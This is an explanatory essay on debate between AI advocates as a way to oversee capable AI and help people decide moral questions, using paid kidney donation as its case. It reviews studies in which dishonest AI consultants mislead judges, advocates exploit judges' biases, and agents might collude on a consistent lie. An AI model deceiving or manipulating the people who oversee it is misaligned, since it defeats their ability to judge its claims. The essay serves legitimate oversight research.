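# Using Opposing AI Advocates to Help People Decide Moral Questions

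## What debate between AI advocates is and why it is proposed for moral questions

In a debate between AI advocates, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, picks one. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Debate has also drawn interest for moral questions because AI systems can now out-argue people, so someone who asks one what is right may adopt its opinion, or whatever opinion its operator prefers, without noticing the change. An equally skilled AI arguing the other side might prevent that. A simpler method that might also work is to have the person read a steelman of every position, which is the strongest honest statement of it, even if the writer rejects it.

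### A dispute that one adviser could settle either way

People disagree about whether a health service may pay living people for a kidney. In England, Rodger and Venter have proposed that the National Health Service (NHS), as the only lawful buyer, offer donors £35,000 tax-free, which they could decline. Armitage (2025) defends the plan and suggests amendments in *An Even Fairer Exchange*. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), would give anyone who donates a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. Many bioethicists call that idea "immoral" and "exploitative", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *It's illegal to pay people for organs* (2024). Johns Hopkins scheduled a public debate on the bill, *The Organ Donation Dilemma* (2026), for May 15, 2026.

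Suppose an undecided member of a hospital ethics committee consults an AI adviser that someone has told to argue for paying organ donors. The adviser can start with the British waiting list, which by Armitage's figures grew from 3,525 patients in March 2021 to 6,250 in March 2024, while between 275 and 304 people a year died waiting. It can point out that soldiers and construction workers accept money for risking their lives. It can also cite Israel, which has given donors a month's salary and cheaper health insurance since 2008. According to Works in Progress' *The End Kidney Deaths Act*, about half of Israel's transplants in 2022 came from living donors, compared with 15 percent in the United States.

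If told to argue the opposite side, the same adviser can cite Kate Greasley's warning that paid donors "will self select on the basis of poverty and desperation", so that kidneys pass from the poor to the rich. Armitage quotes this warning in order to answer it. The adviser can also cite Alexander Capron, an emeritus professor of law and ethics, who told Michigan Public (2024) that once people can buy a thing "the givers stop giving".

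Both speeches can mislead even if every sentence in them is true. The first leaves out that Israel's reform coincided with a recruitment effort by nonprofit groups, so the payments may not explain the whole effect. The second leaves out a study of 57,896 American donors in which Gill and colleagues found that donation was most common in the highest income group and least common in the lowest. A committee member who hears only one speech has no easy way to know what it leaves out.

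Some of what moves her will be reasons, meaning considerations that bear on whether payment is right, such as the deaths on the waiting list. Some will be rhetoric, meaning features of presentation that move a judge without bearing on the question, such as saving a harrowing story for the end. If the adviser has learned that her brother is on dialysis and works on her guilt, that is manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits her assessment of reasons. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, since a harrowing story can also contain a real reason.

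### The single adviser as a comparison

Researchers usually compare debate with a formal version of this lone adviser, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) named consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge sees two possible answers, one of them correct. A coin flip decides which answer a single consultant argues for, so the consultant argues for the correct one half the time. The judge and consultant take turns, and the judge may ask questions and decides when to stop. The consultant gets twice the text allowance of a single debater, which keeps the amount of argument per round equal across the two designs.

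The coin flip is there because Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as the worst case of a problem in training chatbots. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and if raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, training rewards sounding truthful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges were less accurate with stronger consultants because they agreed with those consultants more often.

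Those experiments used questions with known answers, so the experimenters could score the judge. The kidney dispute has no known answer. Evidence could in principle settle whether payment would raise or lower the number of donors, but not whether offering a poor person money for an organ wrongs her, even if she ends up better off. Consultancy can still test whether people's moral convictions depend on the coin flip that assigns the adviser's side. They do if two similar groups hear the same adviser argue opposite sides and come away with opposite convictions.

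### How a debate runs, and how briefs differ

In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the questions concerned a short story that only the two advocates had read. The judge first read the question and gave a probability for each answer, which recorded the judge's prior lean, the side the judge favored before hearing any argument. The advocates, each assigned an answer, then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, the first advocate and the second advocate spoke in turn, using at most 750 characters each. Advocates could use up to 250 of their characters for verified quotations from the story. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and either continued or stopped.

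The scoring gives everyone a motive. The judge receives

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80 percent on the correct answer scores about −0.42; one who ends at 20 percent scores about −2.42. The formula rewards honest probabilities and discourages dawdling. Each advocate's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge ends up giving to that advocate's own answer.

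The advocates' formula still works for the kidney question because it depends only on what the judge believes, so the advocates keep their full incentive to win. But no one can say which answer *p* refers to, so the judge's formula can no longer give the judge an incentive to be right.

An imagined debate shows what a judge gains from the exchange. The advocate for payment cites the deaths. The opponent answers that only desperate people would accept. The first advocate cites the study by Gill and colleagues, in which donation rose with income. The opponent points out that nobody paid those donors, so the study cannot show who would donate for money. The first advocate retreats to one of Armitage's amendments, an income floor that bars the poorest fifth of earners from payment, and the opponent replies that this denies the poorest an offer open to everyone else. The judge now has a narrower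 question to decide, and knows of a weakness in the study that a lone advocate for payment had no motive to mention.

Current instructions to advocates are blunter than this example. In the prompts from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a debate lasts three rounds. The advocate may not concede. It should use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and remember that winning is the primary objective.

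In the alternative design, which has no contest, one or more AI systems write a steelmanned brief for each position, and the person reads them all before deciding. There can be more than two briefs. On kidneys, there could be one for cash, one for Armitage's suggestion of tax or pension benefits instead, one for covering donors' expenses only, and one for no payment at all. The nearest arrangement that researchers have tested is the "double consultancy" of *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which the judge reads a consultant's case for each of two answers side by side, with no rebuttals. The gap between its results and those of debate indicates how much refutation matters. Double consultancy differs from the steelman design, though, because its consultants are trained to persuade, while a steelman has to be honest.

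### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began from a problem in training. People can demonstrate some tasks for a machine to imitate. They cannot perform others but can still recognize good work. For a third group they cannot even do that, because the flaws are too subtle, and they need help finding them. Their answer was a game with five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
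2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge decides who won, under an instruction such as "the agent who said the most useful true thing".
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. The paper supports the claim with a formal argument by analogy with complexity theory.

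Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of vacation. One agent answers Alaska, the other Bali. Bali leads because it sounds warmer, until the first agent says that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and wins if no better objection exists. The agents follow one line of argument instead of listing every consideration. If both are strong, their choice of this line is evidence that the others would have ended the same way. This method suits questions where an answer has a decisive flaw, but it suits the kidney question less well, because deaths, exploitation and the loss of unpaid donors must all be weighed together. Irving and colleagues recognized this difficulty and suggested that one agent summarize the balance of considerations and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they were unsure whether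 this works in general.

Two features of the original proposal are now partly overlooked. First, debate was a training method. Once the agents had learned from many judged debates, a user could take an opening answer and skip the argument, whereas a person deciding a moral question would want to read it. Second, the agents could choose their own answers and agree with each other, and the judge could reward a well-defended admission of ignorance. Most later experiments assign sides so that one advocate has to defend the wrong answer. This helps with measurement but removes the protection that "no one is forced to lie".

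Irving and colleagues were cautious about morality. They thought a reader could easily accept debate for telling cats from dogs in a photograph and still doubt it for complex moral questions, and they asked whether people could be argued out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues also admitted that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They saw no easy way to avoid this, because rewarding both agents for apparent honesty would let them collude on a consistent lie. They listed an experiment on moral questions with biased judges as future work.

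### The call for tests with people

Irving and Amanda Askell took up that item a year later. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued that a major uncertainty about debate was whether people are good enough judges, and that researchers could study this without capable AI by having two people play the advocates and a third judge. They wanted debate to reach roughly the answer a person would give if she had her biases pointed out, all relevant knowledge at hand and unlimited time to think, though they doubted that this answer is always well defined for real people.

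Irving and Askell wanted to start with questions whose answers the experimenters knew, and they recognized that value-laden questions would be harder to score. One of their suggestions builds on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 resumes to real employers. The resumes were identical except that some had names that sounded White and others had names that sounded African American, and the names changed the rate of replies. Irving and Askell proposed adding a few steps of debate to the decision to call a candidate back. No one knows which candidates deserve a call, but most people agree that the name should make no difference, so the experimenter can score whether it did.

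Their informal trials among colleagues suggested that judges should be able to ask questions during a debate. In one debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge had little chance to speak, misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In the next trial, the judges asked questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side.

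Experimenters have since run many debates, mostly on questions with clear answers. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, objected in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that such results may not extend to gray areas. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debate and consultancy on subjective and moral scenarios, but with an AI as judge. The paper lists this as a limitation because a judge's prior beliefs strongly influence decisions on such questions.

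### Older models

Courts have relied on opposing advocates for centuries. Irving and colleagues thought it useful to compare AI debate to a trial because lawyers and expert witnesses explain hard matters to juries that know little about them. But the agents in their 2018 proposal could choose which side to argue, while a lawyer cannot switch to the side she thinks is right. Experiments that assign sides therefore resemble a trial more closely than the original proposal did.

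The Catholic Church institutionalized opposition differently. From 1587, a canon lawyer popularly called the devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, questioning the miracles and looking for faults of character. Pope John Paul II reduced the role in 1983.

John Stuart Mill cites the Catholic Church's office of devil's advocate with approval in *On Liberty* (1859), and his chapter on discussion remains the best-known case for hearing the other side. He says that in morals and politics, unlike in geometry, where all the argument is on one side, the truth depends on a balance between conflicting reasons, and most of the case for any opinion consists in disposing of the case for its rivals. That favors having advocates rebut each other over having them write separate briefs. Mill also says that people must hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them",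 not just from their own teachers. AI advocates may not be able to meet this condition, because an advocate with an assigned side need not believe anything it argues, and one AI that writes every brief looks a lot like the teacher Mill warned about. Where no real opponents exist, Mill says we should invent them and give them the strongest arguments a skillful devil's advocate could devise, which is an early description of a steelman.

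### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that having advocates argue against each other cancels the effect of their persuasive skill. If the advocate for payment uses Israel as an example, the opponent can mention the recruitment drive, and if one advocate plays on guilt, the other can point it out. Tricks should backfire when an equally able opponent is rewarded for exposing them, leaving mostly reasons. On questions with known answers, this should produce a large truth advantage, meaning that an advocate persuades more often when arguing for the true answer than for a false one.

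The rival prediction is that opposition rewards the better performer. Both advocates work only for the judge's approval. If she responds to confidence, vivid stories or agreement with her prior lean, both will learn to supply them, and the verdict will go to whichever side they happen to suit. This is judge exploitation, which means winning by using a judge's errors instead of by being right. On the kidney question, one side can tell a vivid story about a dying patient, and the other about a debtor selling an organ. Exposing a trick helps only if the exposure sways the judge more than the story does.

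Irving and Askell gave a reason to think that each prediction could hold for some judges. They described debate as an amplifier that improves the judgment of a biased person who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias, and worsens the judgment of a person who welcomes whatever confirms her bias. On this view, debate helps judges whose ability is above some threshold and harms the judgment of those below it. They offered the threshold as an intuition, did not know whether most people are above or below it, and warned that it could vary widely between questions.

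## Deciding what a good moral verdict would look like

Irving and Askell's threshold assumes that someone can tell whether debate has improved a person's judgment, but moral questions have no answer key. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) argues that this undercuts the use of debate in contested domains, because researchers validate debate against known answers. A designer who still wants to use debate there has at least four standards for a good verdict to choose from: it is correct, the judge would still endorse it after calm reflection, it does not depend on irrelevant things such as who spoke first, or it responds to reasons.

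### Correctness

A debate succeeds by the standard of correctness if the judge ends up with the true answer. This standard presupposes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whether or not anyone agrees with them. If realism is right, a unanimous ethics committee can still be mistaken about paying donors, as whole societies were about slavery.

Nobody can score a verdict this way, though, so a designer has to use a proxy, such as the opinion of many people. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), a paper on an AI system that predicts people's moral judgments, gives an argument a realist could make for this proxy. One guess at the number of marbles in a jar may be far off, but the average of many guesses comes closer. Averaging works when people err in different directions. However, people of the same era often share a moral error, and if a thousand judges had all heard the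 same AI advocate, averaging their verdicts would not reveal an error it had taught them all.

### Endorsement on calm reflection

The political philosopher John Rawls described a method, reflective equilibrium, that doesn't require a known correct answer. A person starts from her considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is reasonably well informed and calm and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. She looks for principles that would explain these judgments and considers the arguments for rival principles. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one of them, and she continues until her principles and judgments agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. By this standard, a verdict in a debate is good if the judge would still hold it at the end of such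 a process.

Suppose the committee member believes that nobody should profit from another person's desperation, and that an army may pay soldiers for risking their lives. She might reconcile the two by deciding that payment for risk is acceptable when the person has a decent alternative. That principle would lead her to favor Armitage's income floor. But if her brother is on dialysis, she has a stake in the answer, and her judgment about kidneys does not yet meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment.

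Rawls conceded that a person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect where she ends up. A debate is part of that course. Suppose the advocate for payment convinces her that her unease about selling organs is only squeamishness. A month later she reviews the verdict calmly and endorses it, but the unease that might have made her object is gone, so her endorsement partly reflects how persuasive the advocate was.

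People can endorse moral views that were never theirs. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had people fill in a paper survey of moral opinions and then used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found limits to the effect in Argentina. Their reversals did not change how people intended to vote, and people were less confident in the reversed answers even when they had not noticed the switch. Neither experiment tested persuasion by argument, so neither shows how much a debate changes a person. But they suggest that a judge's fluent defense of a verdict is weak evidence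 that she holds it, and that her confidence may be more informative.

Judging the verdict instead by the values the judge held before the debate would leave no room for her to learn better ones. The philosopher Michael DePaul defends a version of reflective equilibrium in which a person may undergo a moral conversion and reject her starting beliefs, and some conversions are improvements. Whether a change is acceptable depends on how it came about. One family of theories of autonomy requires "procedural independence", meaning that a person's reflection must be free of manipulation and similar obstructions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that such theories must then spell out what this independence involves.

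### What counts as manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Almost nothing an AI advocate does will bypass reason if that means working the way subliminal advertisements are imagined to work, because the judge reads and thinks about its arguments. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely, as influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers framing effects. For example, some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent fatality rate. But the definition misses guilt trips, which the target usually notices.

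Noggle's 1996 definition is a trickery account. It holds that a manipulator tries to make a person's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of their norms, by getting her to believe something false, dwell on something less relevant to the choice, or feel an emotion that does not suit the situation. The attention norm explains how the two kidney speeches can be manipulative without containing a false sentence. Pressure accounts also cover cases such as a doctor who lets a patient know he will be upset if she refuses a drug. In 2025 Noggle proposed that pressure and trickery both work by inducing a mistake, since a person who gives in to pressure acts against her better judgment.

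Definitions of manipulation that depend on what the manipulator thinks are hard to apply to AI advocates. On some trickery accounts, a manipulator must be trying to instill something that he himself regards as faulty. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's the most significant influencer-centered account. An advocate with an assigned side may have no opinion about kidneys, so it is unclear how such a test would apply. Michael Klenk's definition needs no such opinion, because it says that a manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to her. Any advocate rewarded only for winning the judge's vote fits this definition, even when it wins with a sound argument, so the definition doesn't separate sound arguments from tricks, as a designer needs to do.

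For that purpose, it is better to define manipulation by how it works, as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's assessment of reasons. The word "exploits" comes from Massimo Renzo, who argues that manipulators use a person's reasoning to make her respond badly to the reasons she has, rather than switching it off. Renzo also requires manipulation to be intentional, but this definition does not.

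Noggle objects that defenders of such accounts have not said which of the many notions of a reason they mean. This problem arises in the kidney debate. Playing on the committee member's guilt exploits her if the guilt is misplaced. But if voting against payment would be a serious wrong, guilt may be the fitting response, and Noggle allows that inducing it might then not be manipulation. People on either side can easily condemn false statistics and framing tricks, but nobody can identify every case of manipulation without taking some view of the moral question.

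### Invariance

A verdict is invariant if it stays the same when only irrelevant things change, such as the order of the speeches, their wording or the identity of the speaker. The idea comes from the old principle that like cases should be treated alike. An experimenter can test for invariance by running the same debate twice with the order reversed. If the verdict flips, the experimenter knows there was an error, even without knowing which verdict is right. Calm reflection may not remove such errors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order and framing affected professional philosophers' moral judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

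In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) used invariance to test eight AI models. They wrote 1,000 short moral cases, added distractions such as unrelated emotional stories or old chat histories, and asked each model to list the morally relevant features with and without the distraction. The distractions often changed the number of features a model listed but had little effect on their content. On a measure where identical content scores 1, the two lists for the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69.

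Kilov and colleagues warn that a model could pass perfectly by giving the same generic answer to every case. A judge who always approves of paying donors also has a perfect record, since no change of order or wording will change her answer. Invariance alone is therefore easy to achieve, and a developer can train a model to be consistent without improving its judgment.

Someone also has to decide what is irrelevant. Kilov and colleagues asked two experts to check a sample of the details they had added, and the experts agreed almost completely. Relevance is harder to settle in the kidney dispute. "Compensating donors" and "buying organs" can describe the same policy, but an opponent of payment will say that the difference between them is exactly what is in dispute. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists emotional salience and closeness of relationship among the features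 that shift people's moral judgments. A strict impartialist would call closeness irrelevant, but most parents think they owe more to their own child. Who is speaking can also matter, because a surgeon's word on the risks of surgery is better evidence than a salesman's.

### Sensitivity to reasons

A verdict should also change when someone adds or removes a real reason, and the always-yes judge fails this standard. If the British plan loses its income floor, a judge who approved it because the floor protects the poorest should become less favorable. If she does not, her approval rested on something else. Her final vote may still be yes, because other reasons can outweigh the loss, so a change in her confidence is the better sign. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) combines this standard with invariance and calls the result "moral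 robustness", which requires morally significant changes in an agent's behavior to be proportional to morally significant changes in the circumstances. A judge can therefore fail by responding too little to an important change or by changing her verdict when nothing important has changed.

The best-known similar idea in philosophy is Jürgen Habermas's view that only the "unforced force of the better argument" should settle a discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out the rules he thought this requires: anyone able to speak may take part, question any assertion and introduce any other; nobody may coerce anyone; and speakers assert only what they believe. He also held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in such a discussion. In AI debate, by contrast, advocates with assigned sides are not sincere, and the debtor who might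 sell a kidney does not take part, so an AI has to speak for her.

Habermas gives less help with what makes one argument better than another. *Habermas and the force of dialectical argument* objects that he never explicitly discusses the theories of meaning and inference that his idea depends on, and that he usually assumes words have one fixed meaning. It points out that scientists also argue by metaphor and analogy. The advocate who compares kidney donors to soldiers is doing the same. That comparison is strong if physical risk matters and weak if desperation does, and the judge cannot decide which matters without already having a view of the reasons.

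Henselmans and colleagues try to avoid this by scoring how well an AI model can defend its verdict, whatever it is. The model responds to a moral dilemma, and an AI judge identifies the type of argument it used, such as an argument from consequences. The judge then asks the critical questions for that type of argument, and two AI judges score the answers on whether the claims are believable, relevant and sufficient. A defense based on consequences and one based on duties can both score highly, so opposite verdicts on kidneys could both pass. A good defense may also not show why the model reached its verdict. Across 200 dilemmas, every model they could compare used a different type of argument in its public justification than in its earlier reasoning at least a fifth of the time.

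### Whether vivid suffering is a reason

Suppose the advocate for payment describes one patient's week: three long dialysis sessions, the exhaustion afterward, and a daughter who has stopped asking when her mother will be well. The judge was undecided and now favors payment.

One view is that rhetoric moved her. She already knew that patients on the waiting list suffer and die, so if the description told her nothing new, something other than a reason moved her. Luck also determines which suffering an advocate can make vivid. The patient has a name and a daughter, while nobody can describe the volunteer who would have donated for free but was put off by the payments. Peter Singer makes a related point about why people object more to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to diverting the trolley so that it kills someone. He argues that the difference reflects emotional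 responses that evolved when people could kill only at close quarters, and that it has no moral importance. A judge's response to a single visible patient might also be an evolved reaction without moral importance.

The other view is that she had not fully understood the reason until she heard the description. A person can know how many people die waiting each year and still have little idea what that means. If suffering is bad because of how it feels, an accurate description of how it feels is directly relevant to the question, and a number alone may mislead her by making the deaths easy to ignore. Noggle notes that graphic warnings about smoking do not seem obviously manipulative even when they give no new information. The Golden Rule also works partly through feeling, by asking people to imagine how they would feel if they were treated the same way, and few would call every appeal to it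 manipulative.

The second view seems right about what a description can do, but the first is right to worry about a contest in which each side describes only the suffering that helps its case. Noggle's norm for attention fits both points, because it implies that a true description can still mislead if it draws more attention than its subject deserves compared with everything else at stake. How much attention the subject deserves is part of the dispute, but a designer can at least check whether the judge still holds the new view after an equally vivid account of the debtor who sells a kidney. This check doesn't help the volunteer whom nobody can describe.

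### What it means to say that a debate went wrong

For a moral realist, a debate about kidneys went wrong if the verdict was false. The verdict could be false even if both advocates were honest, the order in which they spoke made no difference, and the judge still endorsed it years later. It could also be true by luck after the advocates used tricks. A realist can still use the other standards as evidence that a verdict is true. The realist David Brink, for example, holds that reflective equilibrium can provide evidence of objective moral truth.

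Anti-realists deny that any fact makes a moral claim true independently of what people think, but they need not conclude that all verdicts are equally good. An anti-realist can say that the debate went wrong because the judge relied on a false claim about Israel, contradicted a principle she holds, or would disown the verdict if she knew what had persuaded her. Rawls set aside the question of objective truth and called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology".

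Realists and anti-realists can therefore agree about most of the failures that a designer can detect. They disagree about a judge whom the advocates have converted to a new outlook without any detectable trick, and who is now consistent, content, and responsive to what she regards as reasons. A realist can say she is simply mistaken. An anti-realist has to find someone whose standards the verdict violates, perhaps the judge's earlier self or the people the policy affects. A verdict that poor donors could not accept would fail Habermas's principle, however content the judge is. But Christopher McMahon objects that if a norm is valid only when everyone jointly accepts it, it stops being valid as soon as one person departs from it, and nobody can tell that person she is mistaken.

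The disagreement between realists and anti-realists matters more as AI advocates become more persuasive. If the advocates persuaded almost everyone of one view, a realist could still hold that almost everyone was wrong, though this would be hard to find out. An anti-realist could object only by appealing to the standards people had before, which gives anti-realists a particular reason to want a record of what the judges valued before the debate.

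## Debate experiments on questions with known answers, and what carries over to moral ones

Most debate experiments so far have used questions with known answers, so realists and anti-realists can agree on who should have won. How much of the evidence applies to the kidney dispute depends on why debate works when it does.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues had a mathematical reason to hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Suppose someone asks how many prime numbers there are up to 16. The answer is six, but a dishonest advocate says seven. The rules require it to split the range in half and give a count for each half. It says four up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Its opponent points to the false half. The advocate must split that half too, and it says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The opponent points to 13 to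 16. After the next split, the opponent points to 15 and 16, where the advocate has to maintain that there is one prime. If it names 15, the judge only has to notice that 15 is three times five.

A range of 16 numbers is small enough to check without a debate, but the method also works for much larger ones. Suppose an advocate gives a false count of the primes up to a million. Each time the range is split in half, the advocate must give a false count for at least one half, or the two counts won't add up to the total. An opponent who knows the true counts can pick that half to split next. After at most twenty splits, one number is left, and the judge only has to do some addition and test that number.

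The general result comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, *H*, that has to finish in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, *H* can answer only what it can work out. If one AI may hand it a proposed solution, *H* can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. With two advocates, the first can win on question *q* if

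$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that there is some statement *x* that *H* will accept whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. Every extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If debates on longer questions may run longer, perfect play lets *H* decide every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go within a set number of moves. Nobody can examine every possible game, but two perfect players can settle the matter by playing one, and a novice can count the final score.

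The theorem makes demanding assumptions about both the advocates and the judge. The advocates have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Nobody can falsify what the judge finally looks at. As Irving and colleagues point out, it is useless to debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. The judge is also "limited but free of error", and so always gets the last small step right. A judge who thought that 15 was prime would give the win to the liar, however skilled the honest advocate. Debate therefore delivers the answer that follows from the judge's own small verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are true.

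Later theorists have made some of these assumptions more realistic, partly because a dishonest advocate may be able to build an argument too complicated for an equally strong opponent to refute. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) considered claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Suppose an advocate says that two-thirds of the studies on a question support its view, and the judge will accept the view if a majority do. If at most half do, the advocate has misreported at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those it listed as favorable. An opponent who checks one of those at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie, and ten checks will expose it about 94 percent of the time.

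If the advocate claims only 50 studies out of 99, a single misreported study would overturn the majority, so the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, the opponent can object that the claim is too sensitive to single errors, and if the objection is right, the advocate loses. They argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if one of them changed. But their proof still treats human judgment as an oracle whose answer to each small question is final.

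### Experiments with a hidden text

Whether people can judge debates well enough has to be tested, but the first experiment used a program as the judge. Irving and colleagues showed two AI players a handwritten digit and had the program guess the digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, the program was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, one player defended the right digit, the other defended a wrong one, and they took turns choosing the pixels. The right digit won 88.9 percent of the time. The players could not alter the pixels, and they had to name their digits at the start. When the lying player did not have to name a digit at the start, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4 percent.

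Irving and colleagues had no AI that could out-argue a person in 2018, so they made the judge weaker by hiding information. As they put it, this design replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". Most experiments with written arguments have also hidden information from the judge, usually with questions about long stories from a reading test called QuALITY.

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found that extracts from a story helped people answer questions about it, but adding arguments did not. Fourteen paid writers read whole stories, mostly science fiction of about 5,000 words, then wrote short arguments for right and wrong answers and attached extracts from the text. The judges were 194 online workers, who could read the story itself for 90 seconds.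 On the largest group of questions, about half the total, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the extracts added, and 71.7 percent with both extracts and arguments added. The ranking was the same on the other questions. In a follow-up survey, almost a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

One possible explanation was that the two sides never answered each other's arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counterarguments. They also kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. These judges were right 72.2 percent of the time with arguments and counterarguments and 74.8 percent with only the story and extracts, a difference small enough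 to be due to chance.

Michael and colleagues then tested judges who could not read the story themselves. Nineteen people served as both advocates and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. The experiment did not test judges without advocates, but nearly all judges began close to even odds, so they would have been right about half the time on their own. Accuracy in debate was within 8.5 percentage points of the estimated ceiling for someone who could read the whole story, although the advocates quoted only 3.5 percent of the text on average.

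The advantage disappeared when GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, replaced the human advocates. Judges were then right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and even worse at lying. As a dishonest consultant, it fooled judges only 13 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for humans.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from AI advocates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had the AI draft sixteen versions of each argument and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. They recruited 30 human judges, kept 21 after a trial period, and gave each 47 questions. These judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy, and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers. For AI judges the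 figures were 76, 54 and 48 percent. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer also grew as the advocates became more persuasive. Judges who could question the advocates did no better than judges who only read the transcript. This does not fit the informal trials that led Irving and Askell to recommend questions.

Khan and colleagues limited their conclusion to debates where advocates can present verified evidence. In their experiment, software marked a quotation as genuine if it matched the story. Without this check, they wrote, an advocate for the wrong answer "could simply create an alternative narrative", and a judge who had not read the story would have no way to tell.

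### Experiments in which the judge sees everything

A future AI adviser will probably differ from the people it advises in skill as well as in what it has read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested differences between advocates and judges other than what they had read. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and all the judges were AI models. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the advocates, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

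In three of the tasks, the advocates could see an article that the judge could not. Every judge except the weakest was more accurate on these tasks with debate than with consultancy or answering alone, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On five other tasks, which included mathematics, science and logic, the judge saw everything the advocates saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with answering alone, debate gave one middling judge a small gain in accuracy and another no significant gain, and it made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate. On a ninth task, with images, debate and answering alone did not differ significantly.

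Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where an AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. This is closer to advice from a sincerely mistaken adviser, which may be the more likely danger with moral questions. Judges usually accepted a wrong answer chosen by a lone consultant. They noticed the error much more often when an opponent challenged it, but they also rejected more right answers.

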